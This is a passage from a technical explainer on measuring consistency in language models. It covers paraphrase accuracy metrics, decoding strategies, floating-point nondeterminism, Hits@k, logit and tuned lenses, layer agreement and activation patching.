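P(at least one right) = 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

P(all right) = 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.006%

A model that knew none of the answers would therefore score 74% on any-wording accuracy and almost 0% on all-wordings accuracy. Even with a 5% chance of being right on each wording, a model would answer at least one of eight wordings correctly about a third of the time.

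Multiple choice makes the problem worse. In the October follow-up, 20 models had a median any-wording accuracy of 87% on MMLU, with a median of seven wordings per question. Random guessing among the four options for each wording would also score 87%. The models were clearly doing more than guessing at random, since they answered a median of 46% of the questions correctly in every wording, but any-wording accuracy alone could not have shown this.

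The argument works better for SimpleQA. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned first, it attempted an answer in 78% of cases but answered only 4.7% of the questions correctly in at least one wording. Its guesses evidently seldom succeed, which makes it more credible that GPT-4.1's 49% reflects facts it has learned. But a stronger model may also guess better, so this comparison is not conclusive.

A better control is to check whether a success repeats. The October follow-up defines a suitable measure, although it uses it for a different purpose. Let A be the share of wordings of a question that the model answers correctly. The chance that a success on one wording recurs on a fresh wording of the same question is:

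D = average of A² / average of A

If the model has the same chance of guessing correctly on every question, D equals its average accuracy. If it answers each question correctly in every wording or in none, D is 1. In the July paper, Llama-3 8B averaged 26.6% accuracy on MATH-500, and its answers to two wordings of a question differed in correctness 11% of the time. These figures put the average of A² at roughly 0.21 and D at nearly 0.8, so most of the model's successes were not independent lucky guesses. The true value of D is a little lower, because this calculation can draw the same wording twice.

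A tester can split each question's paraphrases into two halves, use the first half to select questions the model answers correctly at least once, and count correct answers only in the second. A model that guesses with a 20% chance of success will be right on about 20% of the paraphrases in the second half, no matter how many it got right in the first.

Repeating a question cannot distinguish a stored fact from a consistent guess, since a model might answer "basketball" for any tall American athlete. To check for this, the tester could invent an athlete, describe him in the same general terms as Jordan, and ask for his sport in the same wordings. If the model answers "basketball" just as often, its answer about Jordan is not evidence that it has stored a fact about him. Neither repetition nor this comparison can show that a model lacks a fact, since it may have stored one that none of these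 questions retrieves.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues also suggests that any-wording accuracy includes some luck. They trained Qwen3-8B further on difficult paraphrases, then tested it on new questions reworded by several models. With paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, all-wordings accuracy on a set of simple factual questions rose from 5.7% to 18.3% and average accuracy from 21.6% to 26.3%, but any-wording accuracy fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. Any-wording accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. The training may have erased some facts, but we would also expect this pattern if the model's answers varied less between wordings, giving it fewer chances to guess correctly.

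### Multiple-choice tests and verdicts about knowledge

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) studied rewording on a much larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions in a benchmark. Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from changes in meaning.

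Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had also memorised the original wording of older benchmarks, though the correlation with a benchmark's age was weak and not statistically significant. The July results are evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation, because many models also failed on the original wording but succeeded on a paraphrase.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller ones, so the more consistent small models tended to be wrong more often. Lunardi and colleagues only partly explain this negative correlation. Six small models had almost identical accuracy scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. The simplest explanation is that they chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent without any knowledge of the subject. Shuffling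 the options between wordings would reveal this, but the researchers kept the order fixed.

Rewording a question can also change whether a tester concludes that a model knows the answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) examined six methods for sorting questions into those a model can answer and those it should decline. The methods include setting a threshold on token probability, probing the hidden states, and asking the model whether it needs more information. The researchers added spaces or typos, shuffled the answer options, or put a solved example in front, rather than paraphrasing the questions.

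Their main score compares two runs of a method. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of questions that the method marks as known in each run, their overlap is:

|A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

They compute the same ratio for the questions marked as unknown and take the harmonic mean of the two. For the token-probability method on Mistral-7B, the score was 0.74 when extra spaces were added and 0.40 when the options were shuffled. The lowest scores exaggerate how often verdicts changed. The method that asks the model whether it needs more information scored only 0.04 on Mistral-7B when a solved example was added, yet 79% of the verdicts stayed the same. The example answered "No" to that question, and the model probably copied it, so the method marked hardly any questions as unknown and the overlap for that group was close to zero.

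Different methods also contradicted each other, and in the worst case two agreed on only 7% of the questions for the same model and prompts. Poorly chosen thresholds caused part of the problem. Some were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01, so those methods rejected or accepted nearly everything. Replacing these extreme thresholds with 0.5 raised one score from 0.05 to 0.48.

As with accuracy in the paraphrase studies, changing the prompts barely affected these methods' overall performance but did change how they classified individual questions. When the method used the model's stated confidence, the standard score for detecting unanswerable questions was 0.65 with the original prompts and 0.64 with extra spaces, typos or shuffled options. Zhao and colleagues also found that classifications were not reliably more stable for larger models. A tester who needs to know whether a model can answer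 a particular question should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including setting the threshold, with several variations of the prompt.

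## Measuring decoding consistency from token probabilities

Rewording a question changes the token probabilities themselves, whereas changing the decoding strategy affects only the choice of a token from them.

### Five strategies on one distribution

Suppose a model has to count the full stops in a string, and it gives "4" a probability of 0.55, "3" a probability of 0.35 and "5" a probability of 0.10. Greedy decoding and beam search both pick "4". For plain sampling, the chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities:

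P(two plain samples agree) = 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10² = 0.435

Top-k sampling with k = 2 drops "5" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.90. The results are 0.611 and 0.389, and agreement rises:

P(two top-k samples agree) = 0.611² + 0.389² ≈ 0.525

Top-p sampling can match any of these strategies, depending on p:

| Strategy | Probabilities of "4", "3" and "5" | Chance that two picks agree |
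|---|---|---|
| Greedy or beam search | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Plain sampling | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.435 |
| Plain sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.695, 0.282, 0.023 | 0.563 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.611, 0.389, 0 | 0.525 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.611, 0.389, 0 | 0.525 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.435 |

Agreement ranges from 0.435 to 1, although the model's probabilities are the same in every row. Anyone who has those three probabilities can calculate the whole table without drawing a sample. For a one-token answer, decoding consistency therefore mostly measures how far the top token leads, though it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. With a top probability of 0.55, two plain samples agree about 30% of the time if the remainder is spread over very many tokens, and 50.5% of the time if it all belongs to one rival. A tester who has the probabilities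 learns little more from the agreement and may as well report the probabilities directly.

### Answers of more than one token

For longer answers, though, the most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model has to name the Californian city where someone was born. It gives "San" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. After "San", the probabilities are 0.5 for "Francisco", 0.3 for "Diego" and 0.2 for "Jose". After "Los", they are 0.9 for "Angeles" and 0.1 for "Altos".

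Greedy decoding starts with "San" and returns San Francisco, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses Los Angeles, which is more probable at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both first words, compares the complete answers and returns Los Angeles. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough.

Disagreement between greedy decoding and beam search therefore shows that the model's most probable answer doesn't begin with its most probable opening, which the first token's probabilities alone can't show. It doesn't show which city is correct. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, so chatbot users will rarely see the answer it finds.

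A complete list of answers with their probabilities would again make comparing strategies redundant, but there are too many possible answers to list. A tester has to choose some of them, and plain sampling is inefficient because it often repeats answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. When the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% when it was eight or more tokens long.

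Beam search returns ten different answers instead, and the tester can weight each by its probability. Fadeeva and colleagues measure how far these alternatives differ in meaning from the greedy answer:

D = Σ w(i) × (1 − s(i))

where s(i) is the similarity in meaning between alternative i and the greedy answer, from 0 to 1, and w(i) is the alternative's share of the ten answers' total probability. This method has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the list. If the list holds a total probability of m, the resulting error is at most 1 − m. The typical random error with n plain samples is at most 1/(2√n), so beam search is sure to be more accurate on average when:

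m > 1 − 1/(2√n)

For ten answers, the threshold is 84%. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met it, but beam search can also be more accurate below the threshold. Across six sets of questions, beam search made the score better at separating good answers from bad ones for all six models, though only negligibly for one.

The same experiments compared agreement among ten samples with the plain probability of the greedy answer. Agreement separated good answers from bad ones better on five of the six models. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement scored 0.63 and probability 0.47 on the base version of Gemma 3 4B. The exception was the version trained to follow instructions, where agreement scored 0.21 and probability 0.29. Agreement probably does better on most models because it compares answers by meaning and so counts paraphrases as support, whereas the probability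 of one text leaves them out. Agreement can therefore add information to the probabilities when an answer can be worded in many ways.

The decoding strategy often matters less. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how well the probability of a whole answer predicts its quality. A score of 100 means that ranking answers by probability matches ranking them by true quality. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on trivia questions, the score was 63.0 with greedy decoding, 63.7 with temperature sampling, 61.8 with top-p sampling and 63.6 with beam search. But for Zephyr-7B, beam search lowered the score from 64.9 to 53.3.

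Answer quality did not depend on the decoding strategy in a simple way either. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 11.4 with greedy decoding, 12.2 with beam search and 11.6 with DoLa, a strategy that contrasts the final layer with an earlier one. These scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer, so chatty replies probably score low even when they are correct. In one version of Llama-3-8B, beam search cut the score from 53.0 to 17.1. It also made the model much worse at translation and programming, which suggests a general problem with the output rather than a failure to recall facts. By contrast, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) found that beam search beat greedy decoding in most settings when a model regenerated facts to check an earlier answer.

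### Finding unstable positions

A long answer may have one doubtful token among many safe ones. Liang and colleagues describe two tests for such positions, which they call chaotic points. One compares the two most probable tokens:

p(second) / p(first) ≥ δ

The other counts the tokens whose probability is at least a fraction γ of the highest, and flags the position if there is more than one:

number of tokens with p ≥ γ × p(first) > 1

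In the counting example, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64, so a threshold of δ = 0.5 flags the position. With γ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.275, and both "4" and "3" pass it. The top token always passes, so the count exceeds one exactly when the second token also passes. So with equal thresholds, the two tests flag the same positions. The count is still useful because it shows how many other tokens pass the cut-off.

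In the city example, a threshold of 0.5 flags the first token, where the ratio is 0.67, and the token after "San", where it is 0.6. It does not flag the token after "Los", where the ratio is 0.11 because the answer is nearly settled by then.

Many flagged positions are unrelated to facts. A model may give similar probabilities to "He" and "Jordan" as the first word of a sentence that ends in "basketball" either way. A tester can check whether a position affects the answer by continuing the text from each candidate and comparing the final answers.

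The ratio test has a second use, because it depends only on the gap g between the two highest logits:

p(second) / p(first) = exp(−g)

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 0.69. The gap between "4" and "3" is 0.45. When the gap is close to zero, even a rounding error can change the answer.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

Greedy runs can differ even with identical settings, as the repeated runs on maths problems showed. This can happen because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds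 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, the result rounds back to 1 each time.

The order of addition can depend on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, hosted models give varying outputs mainly because changes in server load alter the batch size.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) isolated this effect in a small Qwen model. Changing only the batch size, from 1 to 32, changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, while repeating the run with the same batch size changed none. All 62 changes occurred where the logit gap was below 0.05, which means the second token was at least 95% as probable as the first. The 31,235 choices with larger gaps stayed the same. A ratio test with δ = 0.95 would therefore have flagged every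 position that changed, and an answer with a gap of 0.45, as in the counting example, would not have changed.

The number format also affects how many choices change. In a separate comparison on the same model, changing the batch size altered 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and none in the 32-bit format FP32.

Changing one token can change the rest of the reply. If 0.19% of tokens changed, and the changes were independent, more than 40% of 300-token replies would contain at least one. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy replies in BF16 and FP16 and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task. When both runs used FP32, all the replies matched.

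Replies can differ in wording but give the same answer. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave identical replies to 41% of school maths problems in the two formats, but the same final number for 58%. Correctness on individual problems can also change with little effect on the average. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in one format and 28 in the other, although 19 problems changed between right and wrong. Paraphrasing produces similar offsetting changes, but here the wording of the problems was identical.

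Long chains of thought leave more room for such changes. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. One pair of replies first differed at a word that was "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% respectively in the first run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second. A tester who saw only the two texts could easily mistake the effect of this near-tie for inconsistency about the answer.

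Three comparisons can separate numerical noise from the effect of the decoding strategy:

1. Repeat a greedy run with the same hardware, number format and batch. Any difference means that something else in the set-up is varying.
2. Change only the batch size or the hardware. Differences now come from numerical noise.
3. Restore the original settings and change only the decoding strategy. Differences now come from the strategy, including any random draw.

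The second comparison needs prompts of several lengths, because a test at one length could wrongly suggest that the model is fully repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect of batch size when the input was 512 tokens long, but a clear one at 256. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 had an effect, but a batch of 32 did not.

Numerical noise affects the frequencies of short answers in repeated sampling much less than it can affect greedy decoding. In the counting example, raising the logit of "4" by 0.05 would increase its probability from 55% to about 56%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a change that small can switch its choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

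### When the correct answer is not the top token

If a tiny change can move the second token into first place, it makes sense to look below the top token for signs of knowledge. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, did this with a measure called Hits@k:

Hits@k = questions with a correct answer among the k most probable tokens / all questions

They report that Llama-3-8B ranked the correct answer first for 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and among the top five for 57.9%. They conclude that the model has stored many facts that it fails to express. In one of their examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability.

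Two problems make the figures less reliable. First, in a detailed table in the same paper, Hits@5 for Llama-3-8B is 48.3% for the most common subjects and lower for the others, so 57.9% cannot be their average. Second, the matching rule is loose. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Boston" would count as a hit for "Washington".

Such accidental matches become more likely as k grows. Qwen2-1.5B answered 1.2% of the questions about common subjects correctly, but it had a matching token among its top 100 for 75.3% of them. Llama-2-70B answered 16.0% correctly but scored lower on Hits@100, at 70.5%. Chance matches could explain why Hits@k and accuracy rank models differently, which Tao and colleagues treat as evidence that Hits@k measures something deeper than accuracy.

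The prompt also told the models to reply "unsure" if they didn't know, which meant that some correct answers were no longer ranked first. To recover them, Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue. Accuracy on DBpedia rose by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points for Llama-3-8B. More than half of this model's original replies had been uninformative, so the method turned fewer than 8% of them into correct answers. Llama-3-70B improved more, from 11.2% to 23.0% on common subjects. These gains are better evidence of suppressed knowledge than a high Hits@k because the model had to produce the whole answer, although some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses.

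A high rank is strong evidence of knowledge only if wrong answers of the same type rank lower. A model that knew nothing about state capitals, but did know the names of some cities in Washington, could put Seattle, Spokane, Tacoma and Olympia in its top five. Olympia would then count as a hit even though the model had no idea which city was the capital. As with guesses in finished answers, the risk is greatest when only a few answers are plausible. (A low rank isn't proof of ignorance either, since a model may recognise a correct answer that it never produces in 1,000 samples.)

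A suitable baseline would use wrong answers of the same type that are about as common and as long as the correct one. For Olympia, these could be similarly prominent cities in Washington. The tester would count how often the wrong answers appear in the top five under the same matching rule. If correct answers appeared for 58% of questions and the matched wrong answers for 50%, most of the apparent knowledge would be knowledge of the answer type. Tao and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

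A tester could also ask for the capital of Oregon in the same words and see where Olympia ranks. If Olympia ranks as high as it did for Washington, its rank there is not evidence that the model associates the city with that state. If Olympia drops sharply and Salem, the capital of Oregon, rises, the model at least associates each city with the right state. The tester would still need to compare Olympia with other cities in Washington, such as Spokane and Tacoma, to show that the model knows which one is the capital.

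## Measuring latent consistency across layers and attention heads

The rank of a token such as "Olympia" in a model's output depends on the last hidden state. A tester who has the weights can rank tokens the same way at every earlier layer to check whether the layers give the same answer before the model outputs a token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Because each layer adds something to the hidden state, the last hidden state equals any earlier one plus all the later additions:

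h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + u(ℓ+2) + … + u(L)

where L is the number of layers and u(k) is what layer k adds. The model then rescales h(L) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W:

logits = W × norm(h(L))

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sets all the later additions to zero:

lens(ℓ) = W × norm(h(ℓ))

The token with the highest logit is then the layer's decoded answer, the one the model would give if the remaining layers did nothing.

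The lens works poorly if the later layers add the same thing on every input. Suppose the last layer always adds 3 to the logit of "False". If a question's final logits are 2 for "True" and 3 for "False", they were 2 and 0 one layer earlier (ignoring the rescaling). The final output gives "False" a probability of 73%, but the lens at the earlier layer gives "True" 88%. The model seems to have changed its answer in the last layer, but that layer only added the 3 it adds on every question.

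*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports large biases of this kind. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities from the logit lens differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token. Layers can also encode the same information along different directions, which the unembedding matrix will decode incorrectly because it is fitted to the last layer.

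The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix A(ℓ) and a vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

tuned(ℓ) = W × norm(A(ℓ) × h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The vector adds what the later layers would add on average, such as the 3 points for "False", and the matrix translates between directions. Belrose and colleagues fit both on ordinary text to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. They use no correct answers, so the tuned lens cannot learn facts from labels, as a probe trained on labelled examples can. A lens fitted to a base model works almost as well on fine-tuned versions of it.

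However, fitting the tuned lens can make the layers seem to agree more than they do. If a middle layer tends to favour "5" on questions where the model eventually answers "4", the lens can learn to map that "5" to "4". Barez and colleagues similarly argue that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps because its purpose is to predict the output.

The choice of lens matters less if a classifier processes the readings. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was correct, using features such as the rank of the output token at each layer. For three Llama models, accuracy was 77.6% to 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.5% to 77.9% with the tuned lens. A classifier can learn to correct for a constant bias in the readings, which a plain count of agreeing layers can't do.

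A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's hidden state would affect the final hidden states at the current and later tokens, averaged over many prompts. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative in the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It shows what the model is disposed to write at some point, not necessarily as the next token, so it is better for studying intermediate steps than counting the layers that match the final answer.

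### Layer agreement

As a formula, the layer agreement that Xie and colleagues measure is:

agreement = (number of layers from 1 to L − 1 with the final layer's answer) / (L − 1)

A model with 32 layers has 31 intermediate ones. If the final layer and 22 intermediate layers favour "basketball", agreement is 22/31 = 0.71.

The score is higher for answers that form early, whether or not they are right. If "baseball" ranks first from layer 5 onward, 27 of the 31 layers agree and the score is 0.87. A correct answer that ranks first only from layer 20 onward scores 12/31 = 0.39.

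Chance agreement also raises the score. On a true-or-false question, a layer that has not settled on an answer will match the final answer about half the time. We would expect a score of 0.71 if only the last 13 of the 31 intermediate layers had settled, since 13 + 18/2 = 22 and 22/31 ≈ 0.71. With four options, the same score would correspond to 19 settled layers, since 19 + 12/4 = 22. Scores from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable. The 31 layers are also not independent measurements, because each layer starts from the previous hidden state and changes only part of it.

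### Weighting answers by agreement

Xie and colleagues tested the measure in May 2024 on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B. They used four sets of true-or-false questions: BoolQ (about a text passage), CoinFlip (tracking a coin through several flips), and PrOntoQA and ProofWriter (both three-step deductions). Each set had at least 500 questions, and the answer to half of them was "true".

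The logit lens was badly biased here too. On PrOntoQA, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore balanced the decoded answers at each layer between "True" and "False". This requires a set of questions and is only fair if "True" is the correct answer to half of them, so it can't be used with a single question or an unknown mix.

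After balancing, chains of thought that led to wrong answers typically had lower agreement. One PrOntoQA question asks whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. The rules imply that she isn't. A chain that followed them correctly had an agreement of 0.875, while one that invented a rule and concluded "True" had 0.656. (Both scores are multiples of 1/32, although the formula gives multiples of 1/31 for this 32-layer model. The program may have counted the embedding as a layer, so anyone reporting the score should state which layers it covers.)

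To choose between answers, Xie and colleagues then sampled 40 chains per question, added up the agreement scores of the chains that reached each answer, and took the answer with the highest total. Suppose 22 chains end in "True" with an average agreement of 0.65 and 18 end in "False" with an average of 0.80. The totals are 14.3 and 14.4, so "False" wins. If the split were 23 to 17 with the same averages, "True" would win, so weights in this range can overturn only close votes.

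These are the average accuracies over the four question sets:

| Model | One greedy chain | Majority of 40 | Choice by probability gap | Weighting by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

The paper reports gains of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points over a single greedy chain. Most of that improvement comes from sampling 40 chains. Weighting by agreement adds 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain majority vote.

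The fourth column uses the gap between the two most probable answer tokens, which requires no access to the layers. Layer agreement does 0.2 to 1.2 points better. When the models first broke each problem into simpler sub-problems, the probability gap did slightly better than layer agreement for three of the four models. Layer agreement carries information about correctness, but a tester can get much of the same information from the token probabilities.

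Some layers are more informative than others. Xie and colleagues also learned a weight for each layer from 500 labelled questions per set, which raised accuracy to 1.5 to 2.3 points above the majority vote. Weights learned on PrOntoQA worked about as well on the other sets. Using labelled examples makes the method more like a trained probe, and it no longer measures agreement alone.

### Why chain of thought lowers agreement

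Chains of thought with higher agreement reach correct answers more often. The relationship is reversed between prompting methods, since using a chain of thought raises accuracy but lowers agreement. Adding solved examples to the prompt generally raises agreement.

To find out why, Xie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B at each layer and reasoning step to predict the correct answer. The probes became more accurate as the written reasoning progressed, so the model was extracting useful information from its own text. But at the last two steps, the probes were more accurate in the middle layers than in the later ones. Attention to the question and the reasoning was strongest in the middle layers, while the feed-forward components most aligned with the final answer were mostly in the later layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the later layers do not fully use what the middle layers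 compute.

Agreement could also fall for a more ordinary reason, without any loss of information. A model that answers at once can settle early on a superficial guess, which produces high agreement and poor accuracy. After a chain of thought, the answer depends on text that attention has to bring to the answer token. If this happens only halfway through the network, the final answer appears later and agreement falls. The attention patterns fit both explanations because they show where information moves, but not what would happen if it moved differently. In either case, a fall in agreement after a change of prompt is not a sign that the answers have become less reliable.

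Liang and colleagues describe a "paradox" of latent and explicit reasoning in their 2024 survey. They argue that a model reasons well while computing a single token, but one token cannot answer a complex question. Writing out the steps makes harder problems solvable, but a long chain can disturb the reasoning inside the network. They suspect that opening words do the same. They suggest looking for a balance between latent and explicit reasoning and note that there is little research on it.

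The results on layer agreement do not establish such a disturbance. It would be more informative to count how many questions a model reliably answers correctly without written reasoning but gets wrong with it. If that number clearly exceeded the variation between repeated samples, the written reasoning would be causing errors on those questions. An improvement in average accuracy could easily hide these errors.

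### Isolating a single attention head

Both lenses are readouts, which record a hidden state without changing the computation. Researchers can also intervene, changing the computation and measuring the effect on the output. Liang and colleagues did this in their full-stop experiment by disabling all but one of a layer's attention heads.

Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer, so this removes 31 of the 32 contributions. The later layers were trained with all 32 and have probably never received anything like the result. Belrose and colleagues raise the same problem about the logit lens, where zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement because a network may rely on the average of what its layers add. Suppose a head always adds between 1.8 and 2.2 in some direction, depending on the question. Its output then varies with the question by at most 0.2 either side of 2. Setting the output to zero moves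 it 2 away from that midpoint, ten times as far as any question does, and the later layers may respond mainly to that shift.

The resulting token therefore shows how a damaged network behaves, and we can't read it as the answer that the remaining head favours. Three changes would make the test more informative:

1. Silence all 32 heads in the layer as a control. If the network still answers "0", as it did with either head in layer 0, the remaining head did not produce that answer.
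2. Replace each silenced output with its average over many other prompts, which keeps the hidden state closer to its normal range.
3. Repeat the test with strings that contain different numbers of full stops. A head that contributes to the count should change the answer when the count changes.

Because the hidden state is a sum that includes each head's output, a tester can also apply the unembedding matrix to one head's output and see which tokens' logits it directly raises or lowers. This readout leaves the network intact but misses any effect the head has through later layers.

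### Correct counts that do not reach the output

Layers can disagree because earlier layers encode a correct answer that later layers suppress. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report this for letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers divided equally between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

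Probes nevertheless recovered the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy at most layers. They were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. So part of the information was already missing there, before any late layer could suppress it.

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one for about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention heads widened it by about 9 points and the feed-forward block by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

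This readout cannot distinguish suppression of the correct answer from a growing preference for a wrong one. The gap between the wrong and correct answers has to be positive at the end, because the model got these prompts wrong. If the early layers give every number a low probability, the gap starts near zero and must grow somewhere, even if the correct count never led. A third number would be a useful control. If the model answers "1" and the correct count is 3, the tester can check whether the late layers lower "3" more than "2". If both fall equally, the layers are only favouring "1", which resembles the constant preference for "True" in Llama-2-7B.

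Datta and colleagues also intervened with activation patching. They ran a model on one prompt and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on a second prompt with a different word or letter, replaced one component's output with the saved version, and measured how far the first prompt's answer returned:

restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the first prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two most probable wrong counts. "Clean" refers to the first prompt, "corrupted" to the second, and "patched" to the second prompt with the replacement. A value of 1 means full restoration, and a negative value means the component lowered the correct count's logit relative to the wrong ones.

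No head specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect of 10% to 15%, which Datta and colleagues describe as a trace of suppression. They kept only prompt pairs in which the model leaned towards the correct count on the first prompt, so this intervention tested cases the model handled fairly well, while the logit-lens results came from its failures. A more direct test would take the failed prompts and replace the late components' outputs with their averages. If this made correct answers of "2" and "3" more common, and not just answers other than "1", it would be good evidence that the late layers were blocking a count the model had already worked out.

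### The layer at which a choice becomes readable

Late layers do not usually make answers worse on multiple-choice questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. At every layer, they ranked the answer letters A to D by their logits. They then looked for the "hard decision layer", where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most.

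| Model | Decision layer | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% |

For each model, the layer was the same on three of the benchmarks, and for two of the models it was also the same on the fourth. It did not depend on whether a question had three, four or five options. Before this layer, decoded answers were mostly close to chance. For Qwen3-4B on a set of common-sense questions, accuracy then jumped from 26% to 87%, about the same as the final 86%.

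The position of the decision layer affects layer agreement regardless of what the model knows. Suppose every layer from the decision layer onwards gives the final answer, and each earlier layer picks one of four letters at random. Expected agreement is then 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Granite. This difference would be little evidence of which model is more certain, so it is better to compare agreement only within one model.

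In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy at the final layer was higher than the average accuracy from the decision layer onwards. The clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B on graduate-level questions, where accuracy fell from 41% to 32%. The fall could be due to a loss of correct answers in the late layers, but with 100 questions it could also be noise.

This evidence shows only when the logit lens can detect the letter, which may be later than when the model settles on the content of the answer. A model could favour "basketball" at layer 15 and convert it to "C" only at layer 25. The form of the label also affects what the lens detects. When the labels were Roman numerals, accuracy in Qwen3-4B rose more gradually, averaging 57% from the decision layer onwards and ending at 77%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's own figures for Llama-3.1-8B show that accuracy on three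 of the benchmarks was 14 to 17 points higher at the final layer, which is evidence against their suggestion that the later layers could be removed without much loss.

### Comparing hidden states across sampled answers

Layer agreement compares many layers within one run. In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) instead compare one layer across many runs. They expect chains of thought that lead to the same answer to produce similar hidden states. If those states differ widely, the chains may have reached the answer for incompatible reasons.

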